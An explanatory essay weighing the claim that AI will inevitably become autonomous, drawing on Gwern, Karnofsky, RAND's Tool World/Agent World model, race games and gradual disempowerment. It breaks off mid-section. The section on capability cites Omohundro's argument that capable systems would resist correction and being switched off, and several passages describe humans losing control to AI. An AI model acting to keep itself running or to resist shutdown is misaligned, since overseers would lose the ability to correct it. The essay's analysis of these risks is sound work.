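# The claim that AI will inevitably become autonomous, and the evidence for and against it

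## What the claim says, and what "autonomous" and "inevitable" mean in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which once required human judgement, such as planning a route, reading a scan or writing a program. Usually a person asks, the software answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer. Towards the end of 2024 companies also began to market "agents", programs that take a goal and carry out the steps towards it themselves. Some technologists hold that, whatever people choose now, this development will lead to AI systems that act, work and decide without human approval. Others reply that people are choosing this outcome and presenting it as inevitable.

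*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) states the claim in its plainest form. The essay was published by Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up the automation of jobs. It argues that the choice between building agents that automate whole jobs and building tools that assist workers is a false one. Agents that fully substitute for human labour "will inevitably be created", it says, because they will be far more useful than tools. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil think a company can choose only whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. They base this on a more general view, supported with a history of inventions and failed bans, that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed, "to a first approximation", which technologies humanity will develop and in roughly what order.

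*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 published the first statement that a technological "singularity", a runaway growth of technology beyond human affairs as we know them, was bound to come. By 2023 the idea had reached the US Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's hearings on AI oversight, found that industry witnesses repeatedly treated the development of AI as unavoidable and that senators adopted the assumption. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) takes the opposing view, objecting that institutions in healthcare, policing and finance are already deploying AI "as if its integration was inevitable rather than a political choice". The two sides often argue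 about different claims, partly because "autonomous" and "inevitable" each have several meanings.

### Four kinds of autonomy

As Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents*, "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents by what they do for the customer, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by how they work, as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of software tools. "Autonomy" is even more ambiguous because it covers at least four things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

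Task autonomy means carrying out work without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. An agent with a good deal of task autonomy would plan the research, read the sources and write up the findings, only occasionally asking for guidance.

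Labour autonomy means replacing a worker altogether, as a robot that cleaned rooms with nobody present would replace a cleaner. Barnett and his co-authors have this sense in mind. It goes well beyond task autonomy, because a worker has to do many tasks and also notice which of them need doing.

Authority autonomy concerns whose decision takes effect. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked one warning system against another and found the error. Nobody had approved the computers' calculations step by step, so the machines had a simple kind of task autonomy, but people still decided whether to strike back. "Handover", the transfer of decisions over an institution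 or a whole society from people to AI systems, is authority autonomy on the largest scale.

Goal autonomy means that a system sets its own ends. Totschnig (2019) notes in *Fully autonomous AI* that engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it picks its own manoeuvres, even though its makers fixed its purpose in advance. Philosophers use the word for something stronger, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. A machine would have this kind of autonomy if it decided, unprompted, to devote itself to knowledge or justice. Most writers on the long-term future of AI doubt that a machine could rationally do this, because giving up its existing final goal would make that goal less likely to be achieved. Totschnig thinks their argument rests on mistaken assumptions about what goals are. He claims only that such a machine can't be ruled out, and doesn't argue that one is feasible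 today.

Researchers have tried to put autonomy on a scale since long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines from a distance, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much of a program's course the AI model decides:

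| Kind of system | What the model does | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on the course of the program | The person controls everything |
| Router | Chooses between basic paths | The person sets how functions work; the system decides when they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs to it | The person sets what the functions do; the system decides how to run them |
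| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | The person sets which functions exist; the system decides which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system |

Feng and his co-authors instead base their scale on the user's role. At the lowest of their five levels, the user is an operator who directs all the work. At the next levels the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, then an approver whom it contacts only in specified risky situations, and finally an observer who can only watch. An agent can rank high on one scale and low on the other. One that can write and run new code has the ability described in the last row of the table, but Feng and colleagues would call its autonomy low if its designers made it consult the user before every action. They also describe the reverse,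 an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. They conclude that autonomy is "a deliberate design decision", separate from capability. This seems right as a point about design, but it leaves open whether designers who are free to choose low autonomy will keep choosing it when their competitors don't.

"Fully autonomous" also has more than one meaning. Mitchell and colleagues mean a system that writes and executes its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, mean one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, which is goal autonomy with the authority to act on it. Both papers argue that nobody should build such systems, which makes sense as advice only if developers can choose not to build them.

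### Tools and agents

Barnett and his co-authors reject a distinction that Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew more than a decade earlier. Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and he argued the matter by email with one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) uses the example of Google Maps, which proposes a route to the user's destination and offers another if the user adds constraints, but "doesn't drive your car".

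A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the example into a definition with two steps. Tools and agents both start by calculating, from the data they have, which action would do best by some measure. A tool then presents that action and its likely consequences for a person to consider, while an agent executes it. A route planner, for example, uses data on roads and traffic to find the best route by a measure such as travel time. A tool displays that route, and an agent sets off along it. The calculation is the difficult part, so Karnofsky inferred that wherever it forms a separate step, programmers can leave out the instruction to act and keep nearly all the benefit. He thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software up to then could run this way.

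Tallinn drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thought that if so little separates a tool from an agent, somebody will add what is missing. He asked whether it wouldn't be "rather trivial" to add a loop that repeatedly queries the predictor and acts on its output, and Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn added that rival groups with such systems would be under enormous strategic pressure to cut the time their machines spend waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but doubted that it mattered much. He thought a reckless owner would rather use the tool to seize power himself than release an agent. To address the worry about a race, his 2012 essay recommends security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

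So, as far as inevitability is concerned, the two men disagreed mainly about whether people would leave a very capable tool as a tool, and hardly at all about whether one could exist. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, complicates the route planner example by pointing out that many drivers do what the planner tells them, and their obedience changes the traffic. A driver who follows every instruction without checking it keeps formal authority but has little control over the route. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before it takes effect, can lose control of the decision in the same way, without anyone redesigning the software.

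### Strict and conditional inevitability

An eclipse is inevitable in the strict sense because it will occur whatever people decide. An outcome is conditionally inevitable if it will occur unless enough actors jointly prevent it. The ruin of an open fishery is an example. One crew cannot save the fish by staying in port, because the other crews will catch them, but a treaty among all the fleets could. A single company or country may see no difference between the two kinds of inevitability, since its own restraint changes nothing in either case. A group of governments could prevent the conditional kind by acting together.

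A third claim is that the outcome is "very likely". A forecaster may put 95 per cent on an outcome because she expects people to choose it, while believing that they could choose otherwise. Fisher and Severini make a related distinction between strong and weak versions of the view that AI will transform society. Vinge held the strong version, and so does the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who called the singularity our "destiny". The philosopher Nick Bostrom held the weak version. He made the outcome conditional on present trends in technology continuing and on machines far more intelligent than people being feasible, and he thought both conditions likely but neither guaranteed. His conditions do not include a joint decision to stop, although that would be one way of breaking the trend.

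Barnett and colleagues argue that people can delay the outcome but cannot stop it. Barriers, in their words, "only delay the inevitable". They set no deadline, so even a prohibition that held for ninety-nine years would count as a delay. They discount the case of human cloning partly because only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. For people alive now, though, a fifty-year delay would bring most of the benefit of prevention. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) makes a claim that is easier to test, because its abstract predicts that the means to create superhuman intelligence will arrive within thirty years.

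Their wording is also less firm than their title. They write that in the long run, systems that fully replace labour "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". Because they claim only that this advantage is likely, their argument does not show that such systems are inevitable.

The strict reading rests on technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines the strong form of determinism as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. The paper argues that determinism rightly draws attention to real physical limits on any future, but understates how institutions and interests shape what people build. This objection applies to the Mechanize essay where it joins "hard physical constraints" to "unavoidable economic incentives" as if the two were equally fixed. Unlike physical constraints, economic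 incentives depend partly on law, because rules on liability, tax and licensing help determine whether an unsupervised system is profitable. Gwern is more careful here. His essay concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will remain, which is compatible with permanent resistance.

### Four premises

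Any version of the claim, whichever kind of autonomy it concerns, rests on four premises:

1. Autonomous systems of that kind are technically possible.
2. They have an advantage over systems that people supervise.
3. Someone will therefore build and use them.
4. Nothing will prevent this for long.

The argument needs all four premises to hold, so small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If a reader gives each premise a probability of 90 per cent, assuming the ones before it hold, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, which is high enough to take seriously but far from inevitable.

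Technical possibility can mostly be judged by controlled tests, which measure how long and how reliably a system can work alone, and by records of what systems do in practice. Years of extra computing power and new methods with no gain on long or untidy work would count against it, though one bad year would not. Fitting a curve to early data is not a safe way to predict such a plateau. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster and long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling curve to early figures on internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini note that the American figure is now near 92 per cent. Tests help less with goal autonomy, because researchers would first have to agree on how to distinguish a machine's own goal from an odd interpretation of the goal it was given.

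The evidence on whether autonomy gives an advantage comes from economic theory, from older cases of automation such as chess and aviation, and from comparisons between AI systems working alone and the same systems under supervision. The argument from advantage would be weakened by a field in which supervised systems kept outperforming autonomous ones after AI had become very capable, once the harm from mistakes was counted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this could happen because one error by an agent that takes many steps in a row can lead to many more, and people then have to spend time finding and repairing the damage. Advantage also depends on the kind of autonomy. An employer may well want a machine that needs no supervisor, but it is hard to see why he would want one that chooses its own goals. Anyone who thinks goal autonomy is inevitable therefore needs a separate argument that such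 goals arise in capable systems without anybody asking for them.

Whether someone will build and use the systems depends heavily on how many people must do so. The statement that such agents "will inevitably be created" requires only one builder. Barnett and his co-authors also expect the automation of virtually all human jobs, which would require most employers in most countries to adopt the agents. Records of use, surveys and the history of independent inventors arriving at the same device are all relevant evidence. If firms went on requiring human approval for years, even though they had capable agents and stood to profit from them, that would be evidence against wide adoption but not against the existence of a few unsupervised agents.

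Strict and conditional inevitability differ on the premise that nothing will prevent autonomy for long. The relevant evidence is the record of past bans and of recent attempts to hold AI back. A durable agreement that kept some form of autonomy out of use, even though it offered large and quick rewards, would refute the strict claim but be consistent with the conditional one. A failed agreement is consistent with both, so a list of failures cannot show that success is impossible. Belief in inevitability can also affect the record itself. Fisher and Severini observe that people who think transformative AI is certain have a reason to try to get there first. If enough governments and companies reason this way, the coalition that could have prevented the outcome never forms, and the failure then looks like proof that prevention was impossible.

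## The argument that competition rewards systems that act without approval

The economic case for inevitability starts from the premise that autonomous systems have an advantage over supervised ones, and that buyers will pay for it. Its best-known statement is the economic half of Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky's suggestion that people could keep advanced AI as a tool. (The other half argues that agents also learn better, which is a separate claim about capability.)

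Gwern first argues that most demand for AI is for results and that people accept advice as a substitute, so a system that delivers the result will sell better than one that stops at a recommendation. An investor, for example, wants a profit. If a share price will hold for only a few microseconds, even excellent advice is of little use to her, because the chance will be gone before she has read it.

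### What waiting for a person costs

The next step in the argument is Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it improves:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose software takes ten minutes to assess an insurance claim and a clerk takes another ten to check it, so p is 0.5. If the software becomes ten times faster, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the office can never work more than 1/0.5 = 2 times as fast as before.

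| Software's speed | Software's time | Clerk's time | Total | Speed-up since the start | Further speed-up if the clerk goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 10 min | 10 min | 20 min | 1 | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 1 min | 10 min | 11 min | 1.8 | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.1 min | 10 min | 10.1 min | 1.98 | 101 times |

Gwern's argument depends mostly on the last column. At the start, removing the clerk would double the office's speed. Once the software is a hundred times faster, removing the clerk would make the office about a hundred times faster. So the faster the software gets, the more speed its owner gives up by waiting for a person.

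*A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, a newsletter essay, reports that AI agents cut audits at the power company AES from fourteen days to one hour. The figure is second-hand, but if it is right and a manager takes one day to sign off each audit, her sign-off would have gone from a fifteenth of the total time to 24 hours out of 25.

Gwern adds that a firm may accept a machine with worse judgement than the person it replaces if the machine is much faster or cheaper. He also expects reviewers to lose their skill because they seldom have to intervene, and thinks they may end up introducing more mistakes than they catch. His evidence comes from chess and aviation, two older cases of automation that a later section examines.

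How much harm a delay does depends on the task. An article from MIT Sloan, the business school, gives the example of emergency braking, where a car's computer starts to brake before the driver has noticed the hazard. Waiting for a human to react is dangerous there, whereas hesitation before launching nuclear weapons is a safeguard. The article puts pricing, delivery routes and customer support closer to braking. That seems right about speed, though a pricing error that nobody notices for a week can also be expensive.

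Amdahl's law also takes the clerk's ten minutes as fixed, but an office can reduce their effect. It can hire more clerks and process more claims a day, though it pays more in wages and each customer still waits. It can also have the clerk check only the claims most likely to go wrong. If she checks one in twenty, she adds an average of half a minute to each claim. With software ten times faster than at the start, the average claim then takes 1.5 minutes, against one minute with no checking, so the office keeps most of the gain. This is close to the approver level on the scale by Feng and colleagues. The pressure to remove the checks returns as the software gets faster, since half a minute of checking is long compared with a tenth of a minute of processing. Still, the law is a much weaker argument against approving some steps than against approving every step.

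### From single steps to whole companies

The Mechanize essay by Barnett and colleagues makes a related argument about scale. They compare giving a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that helps pick up rubbish, with building a humanoid robot that does the whole job. However good the equipment is, somebody still has to be in the room to use it, so the number of rooms cleaned at once can't exceed the number of cleaners. But a manufacturer could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once with no cleaners at all. Barnett and colleagues think this logic applies to virtually every job.

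The comparison with a cleaner and her vacuum cleaner is a good example for labour autonomy, but it leaves out a third design, in which one person supervises a hundred robots from a control room and decides what to do when one gets stuck or finds something valuable under a bed. The company saves almost all of its wages, and a person still has authority over the decisions that matter. The comparison doesn't show whether the company would gain much by dismissing that supervisor too.

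Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, extends the argument to supervisors, managers and owners. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from his Harvard lecture and published as his own view, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than competitors whose human staff use AI. If people's involvement only slows the company down, Ball writes, its managers and owners will have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel." If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose their primacy over commerce, and markets might come to serve machines' demands as much as people's.

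Ball means this as a warning. According to The Harvard Salient's critical account of the lecture, *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that people should stay in charge and proposed agreements between government and industry, backed by incentives, to keep them there. So he accepts that the competitive pressure is real but denies that it makes autonomy inevitable.

The thought experiment depends mostly on the condition that human involvement serves *only* to slow the business down. For that to be true, the managers must catch no mistakes worth catching, and the machines must already know what the owners want. The second condition is odd, because a company exists to do something for its owners and they are the people who can say what that is. Amdahl's law also gives a company much less reason to remove its owners than its clerks. Removing a step that takes a tenth of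 the time makes a process only 1/0.9 times as fast, a gain of about 11 per cent (Gwern says 10). If the owners halted the entire company for one day a year to review its aims, they would lose less than 0.3 per cent of its working time, however fast the machines became. But faster machines would give each review more business to cover, so the owners could keep the final say and still understand less every year of what they were approving.

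### RAND's estimate of what autonomy is worth

The most detailed attempt to quantify the advantage comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as an average person, and firms can make more of them by buying computers. Sytsma describes the two as boundary cases, not predictions.

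Both economies start from a standard equation for output:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the number of workers. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so doubling the number of workers, with everything else unchanged, raises output by about 57 per cent. For Agent World he replaces L with L + ωN, where N is the number of AI agents and each agent equals ω human workers, with ω between 1 and 10.

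The important difference is in how N grows. Agent World spends part of its output on computing hardware, and the number of agents rises with the amount of hardware. More agents produce more output, which buys more hardware. The price of hardware also falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the agents can also help multiply themselves, so their number starts to rise faster than the amount of hardware. Tool World has no such loop, because its workforce grows only as fast as the human population.

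Research works similarly. New ideas raise A, but they become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, a researcher with AI counts as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers without it. In Agent World, the agents are researchers themselves, and by 2045 they outnumber human researchers in many runs.

Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's AI-related numbers, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with different combinations drawn from wide ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Without any AI, the economy grew by 1.8 per cent a year. Growth averaged 2.0 per cent in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in roughly 2 per cent of runs, those in which agents needed a great deal of computing power and had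 little of it, and by only about 0.1 points a year.

The ratio of 3.6 overstates the gap in a typical run. An economy that grows by 5.8 per cent a year for 20 years becomes 3.09 times as large, and one that grows by 2.0 per cent becomes 1.49 times as large, a ratio of about 2.1. At the median growth rates of 4.6 and 2.0 per cent, Agent World ends up only about 1.65 times as large as the other economy.

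The average ratio is so much higher because growth compounds, which gives extreme runs disproportionate weight. If nine runs had a gap of 2.6 points and a tenth had a gap of 14.6, the average gap would be 3.8 points, the same as Sytsma's. But Agent World would be 1.65 times as large in each of the nine runs and 14.5 times as large in the tenth, so the average ratio would be 2.9. Some of Sytsma's actual runs are far more extreme, with Agent World finishing several orders of magnitude ahead. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1 to the average ratio of 1,000 runs.

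Another reason not to read these averages as forecasts is that they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, and he admits that some have little support. The number of agents that a unit of computing power can sustain affects the gap more than any other number. It varies a thousandfold between runs, and he labels his range for it "highly speculative". He calls the agents' ability to multiply themselves "pure speculation". Tools win in 2 per cent of runs, but that figure reflects the chosen ranges and shouldn't be taken as a 2 per cent chance that tools will win.

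The design of the comparison also favours agents. Sytsma assumes that engineers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, and that the change to an agent economy causes no unrest or political backlash. He rules out agents that are less productive than the average worker, though he concedes that present systems may be. He notes that Agent World's lead is unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy held back by the size of its population. He also treats agents and people as perfect substitutes in his equation for output. If some tasks still needed a person, those tasks would limit the whole economy as the clerk limits the claims office. The newsletter essay that describes the AES audits quotes a Stanford study which found that such "weak links" make the acceleration from AI remarkably slow.

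Still, the model is useful for thinking about partial adoption. Agent World gained only a little in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and the enormous gains came where they made up 90 per cent or more. If the real economy behaved like this, cautious adoption would look disappointing for years, which would strengthen the temptation to adopt agents fully. A country that held back during those early years would also lose little.

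Sytsma then calculates that, counting only the years to 2045, a government would prefer Tool World if safety were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's annual output in 2025. He calls this threshold "relatively modest" beside the harm of a catastrophe. If the gap in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times. These are large sums, but even under a model built to show the benefits of autonomy, a government that took the danger of losing control of AI seriously could rationally choose to forgo autonomy. In practice, however, many firms and governments make this decision separately, rather than a single planner, and each counts its own costs.

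### When a person is worth the delay

For a firm, the value of human approval depends on what mistakes cost and who pays for them. In a hypothetical example, an office earns $1 for each case it handles. Software working alone handles 100 cases an hour and gets one wrong. With a reviewer, it handles 50 an hour and gets one in a thousand wrong. Each mistake does $200 of damage.

| Per hour | Software alone | Software with a reviewer |
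|---|---|---|
| Income | $100 | $50 |
| Damage from mistakes | $200 | $10 |
| Reviewer's pay | $0 | $30 |
| Result if the firm pays for all the damage | Loses $100 | Gains $10 |
| Result if the firm pays for a tenth of the damage | Gains $80 | Gains $19 |

A firm that has to pay for all of its mistakes will keep the reviewer, even though the machine is twice as fast without her. If the law lets the firm pay for only a tenth of the damage and leave the rest to other people, it will dismiss her, even though the office then does more harm than good. The technology is the same in the last two rows, and a legislature can move the firm from one to the other by changing liability rules.

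Greater reliability can also reverse the result. If the software alone made only one mistake in a thousand too, it would earn $80 an hour after paying for all the damage, and no plausible reviewer could compete. If the only argument for human approval is the cost of errors, it holds only while people catch errors that machines would miss. Gwern allows for this when he says that buyers will prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse".

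Copies of the same system can all make the same error at once. A software fault in a thousand identical cleaning robots can cause them to break a thousand vases in one morning, while a tired human cleaner might break one. Gwern includes failures of this kind, such as somebody hacking a whole fleet of drones, among the worries that may slow adoption. The ease of copying that makes the robots profitable also makes their worst failures much larger, so a firm or its insurer may want a person to have the power to stop them all.

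Some customers will also pay for human judgement for its own sake. A patient may want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and a defendant may want a person to decide his sentence, even if a machine would have reached the same conclusion faster. But this preference can preserve human approval only in markets where enough buyers share it and continue to have money to spend. Such markets are easier to imagine in medicine or law than in warehouse scheduling.

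### The race as a game

Competition may lead firms to drop human approval even if they would all prefer to keep it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can explain why. In this illustration, two competing firms each choose whether to keep human approval, and a higher number means a better outcome for the firm.

| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B removes approval |
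|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps approval** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A removes approval** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps approval, A can remove it, move faster and take B's customers, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If B removes approval, A gets 2 by doing the same, or 1 by keeping approval and losing customers to B. So A does better by removing approval whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2, with more accidents and no lead over each other, although both would have had 3 if they had kept approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the standard illustration of conditional inevitability.

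The result depends on the numbers. Suppose a regulator fines any firm that removes approval by 2 points. A firm that moves alone now gets 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 it had. If both move, each gets 0, and either would do better to return to human approval and get 1. Keeping approval is now the best choice whatever the other firm does. But the fine works only if the regulator can detect violations. A firm that expects inspectors to catch it less than half the time faces an average penalty of less than 1 point, so it will still remove approval.

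Ball disputes the numbers in another way. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he asked why he should envy another country for being quicker to build machines that it can't control either. If he is right, the reward for moving alone is lower than it looks, perhaps 2.5 instead of 4. Each side then prefers to keep approval as long as the other does, since 3 is better than 2.5, and will abandon it only if it expects the other to. The game then has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on whether they trust each other. Information about what rivals are doing becomes very valuable, because a false rumour can start the race.

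OpenAI describes its own position similarly. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, credit competition with driving progress but call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they say that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, that a pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared standards would keep cautious laboratories from losing out. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman rejects a gradual handover of control to AI and says that avoiding one means dealing with competitive pressure. A leading company may have selfish reasons to want rules that bind its rivals, so these statements aren't disinterested.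 But they are hard to reconcile with the view that companies competing to build AI can only speed up.

The game is harder to change when the players are states, because no authority above them can impose the fine. They have to inspect one another and threaten their own penalties. Barnett and colleagues think the pressure is overwhelming, since any nation that declines to adopt AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". But they are talking about refusing AI altogether, which is a much greater sacrifice than keeping people in charge of it. For that narrower choice, Sytsma's model suggests a slower effect, even with its generous assumptions about agents. In most of his runs, Agent World begins to pull ahead within 10 to 15 years. A decade is enough time to negotiate, although a military advantage could matter much sooner than an economic one.

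### Gradual disempowerment

Any rule that changes the payoffs needs somebody with the power and the motive to enforce it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could weaken both. They describe a process in which people hand over one function after another because machines do each more cheaply. This process is slower than the catastrophes in most accounts of AI, which involve machines suddenly seizing power or people misusing them, and it requires no plot or sudden leap in capability.

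Their argument starts from why economies, cultures and states serve people's interests, to the extent that they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The larger reason, they think, is that these systems have always needed people. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. Firms pay people because they need workers, and they produce what people want because workers spend their pay on it. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had to offer them schooling, law and some say in government. Nobody has seen how these institutions behave when they can do without people's work, so it is easy to overlook how being needed protects people.

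If AI replaces that work, the protection weakens. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that give AI systems more control, first in routine tasks and then in decisions about investment and supply. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so fewer could do the work if employers wanted them back. The changes then reinforce one another. Companies can spend some of their profits from automation on influencing laws and public opinion, and new laws can make automation more profitable still. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Ball similarly notes in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers willing to obey, and that autonomous systems may remove that need.

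Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through shares or government payments, but they have less and less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment is easy to miss while it happens, since growth is high and most people are comfortable. Customers who pay for human judgement would also lose influence in this way, because their preference affects the market only in proportion to their share of the money.

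This argument is stronger than the one about a race between two firms, because it explains why people might fail to coordinate even when they can see the problem. But it doesn't independently support the economic premise. Kulveit and colleagues assume, as Gwern does, that oversight will put a firm at a serious disadvantage, and they give reasons for this but don't measure it. If a reviewer's work is worth more than the delay it causes, or if occasional approvals are enough to keep owners in control, the process stalls early. One of the pressures they describe is also a product of policy. Employers pay taxes and social contributions on human workers and must meet safety standards for them, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. A government that taxed human workers and AI systems alike would remove some of the incentive to replace workers with AI.

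Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment a substantial risk and propose ways to slow or avert it, though they stress that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. At most, they claim that disempowerment is inevitable unless people intervene, and the time to intervene is limited. A government has the most reason to protect human control while it depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers, and that dependence shrinks if it lets automation proceed.

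## The argument that more capable systems become more autonomous

If autonomy comes with capability, even a laboratory with no rivals or customers might end up with autonomous systems. In the other half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that it does, because systems that can act also learn better. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist correction, even if nobody had asked it to. Gwern's argument is mainly about task autonomy, while Omohundro's bears on authority, because a machine that stops people from switching it off has taken a decision away from its owners.

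### Choosing what to learn from

In the most familiar kind of machine learning, people label examples with the right answers and give them to a program that looks for a rule. Many of the examples add little. Gwern imagines an image classifier with 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. Another dog photograph would hardly help, and the program can label 99 of the 100 correctly by always answering "dog". It would learn faster if it could request more photographs of cats, an approach researchers call active learning.

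The advantage can be very large. Suppose a rubber seal always holds below some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees and always fails above it, and an engineer wants to find that temperature. With a fixed plan, she chooses all her test temperatures in advance and spaces them evenly. Nine tests, at 10, 20, 30 degrees and so on, give her the answer to within 10 degrees. With an adaptive plan, she tests at 50 degrees first, then at 75 if the seal holds or 25 if it fails. Each test halves the remaining range.

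| Number of tests | Range left by the fixed plan | Range left by the adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 degrees | 12.5 degrees |
| 9 | 10 degrees | 0.2 degrees |
| 19 | 5 degrees | 0.0002 degrees |

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* applies the same method to a program that finds the dividing line between two classes. If the program needs a million labels when it takes examples at random, it needs only about 20 when it chooses the examples itself.

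Real data are rarely so tidy. Two patients with identical test results may have different illnesses, so even the best rule makes some mistakes, and this limits how many labels a program can save by choosing its examples. In the tidy case, choosing them cut the number of labels by a factor of 50,000. By Dasgupta's formulas, the factor is only about ten, ignoring constants, if the best rule is wrong in a tenth of cases and the program has to come within one percentage point of that error rate.

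A program that chooses its own examples can also settle on the wrong rule. Dasgupta describes data in four clusters, two large and two small. The program's first random examples will probably all come from the large clusters. If it then requests labels only for cases near its current dividing line, it keeps sampling one small cluster and never samples the other. It settles on a rule that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, although another available rule is wrong only 2.5 per cent of the time, and no number of further labels chosen this way will correct it. Researchers have found methods that avoid this problem, but these methods give up some of the narrow focus that made the simple one attractive.

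Gwern finds similar advantages elsewhere in machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing, and an automated search can choose the network's design. A system can learn some things only by trying them. Random movements almost never make a robot arm grip an object, so a data set of them would contain almost no successes to learn from. A robot can make progress by trying a movement, seeing the result and adjusting. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional standard by predicting human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

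Most of these advantages require very little autonomy in the ordinary sense. AlphaGo made its own choices in a great many practice games but had no power over anything outside them. Gwern answers that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, and that a system can do more when it controls more of the surrounding layers. That is a fair point when the facts have to come from the physical world, as they do with the seal. But the engineer's manager could approve each of the nine tests before she ran it, and the adaptive plan would still find the temperature to within 0.2 degrees, only more slowly. Since human approval only adds delay, the argument from learning depends at this point on the economic argument about the cost of delay.

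### The proof that agents include tools

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can do everything that a tool can, because it can decide to take no action beyond giving its answer. If T is the set of things the tool can do and A is the set of things the agent can do, then T is part of A, and so:

best result in A ≥ best result in T

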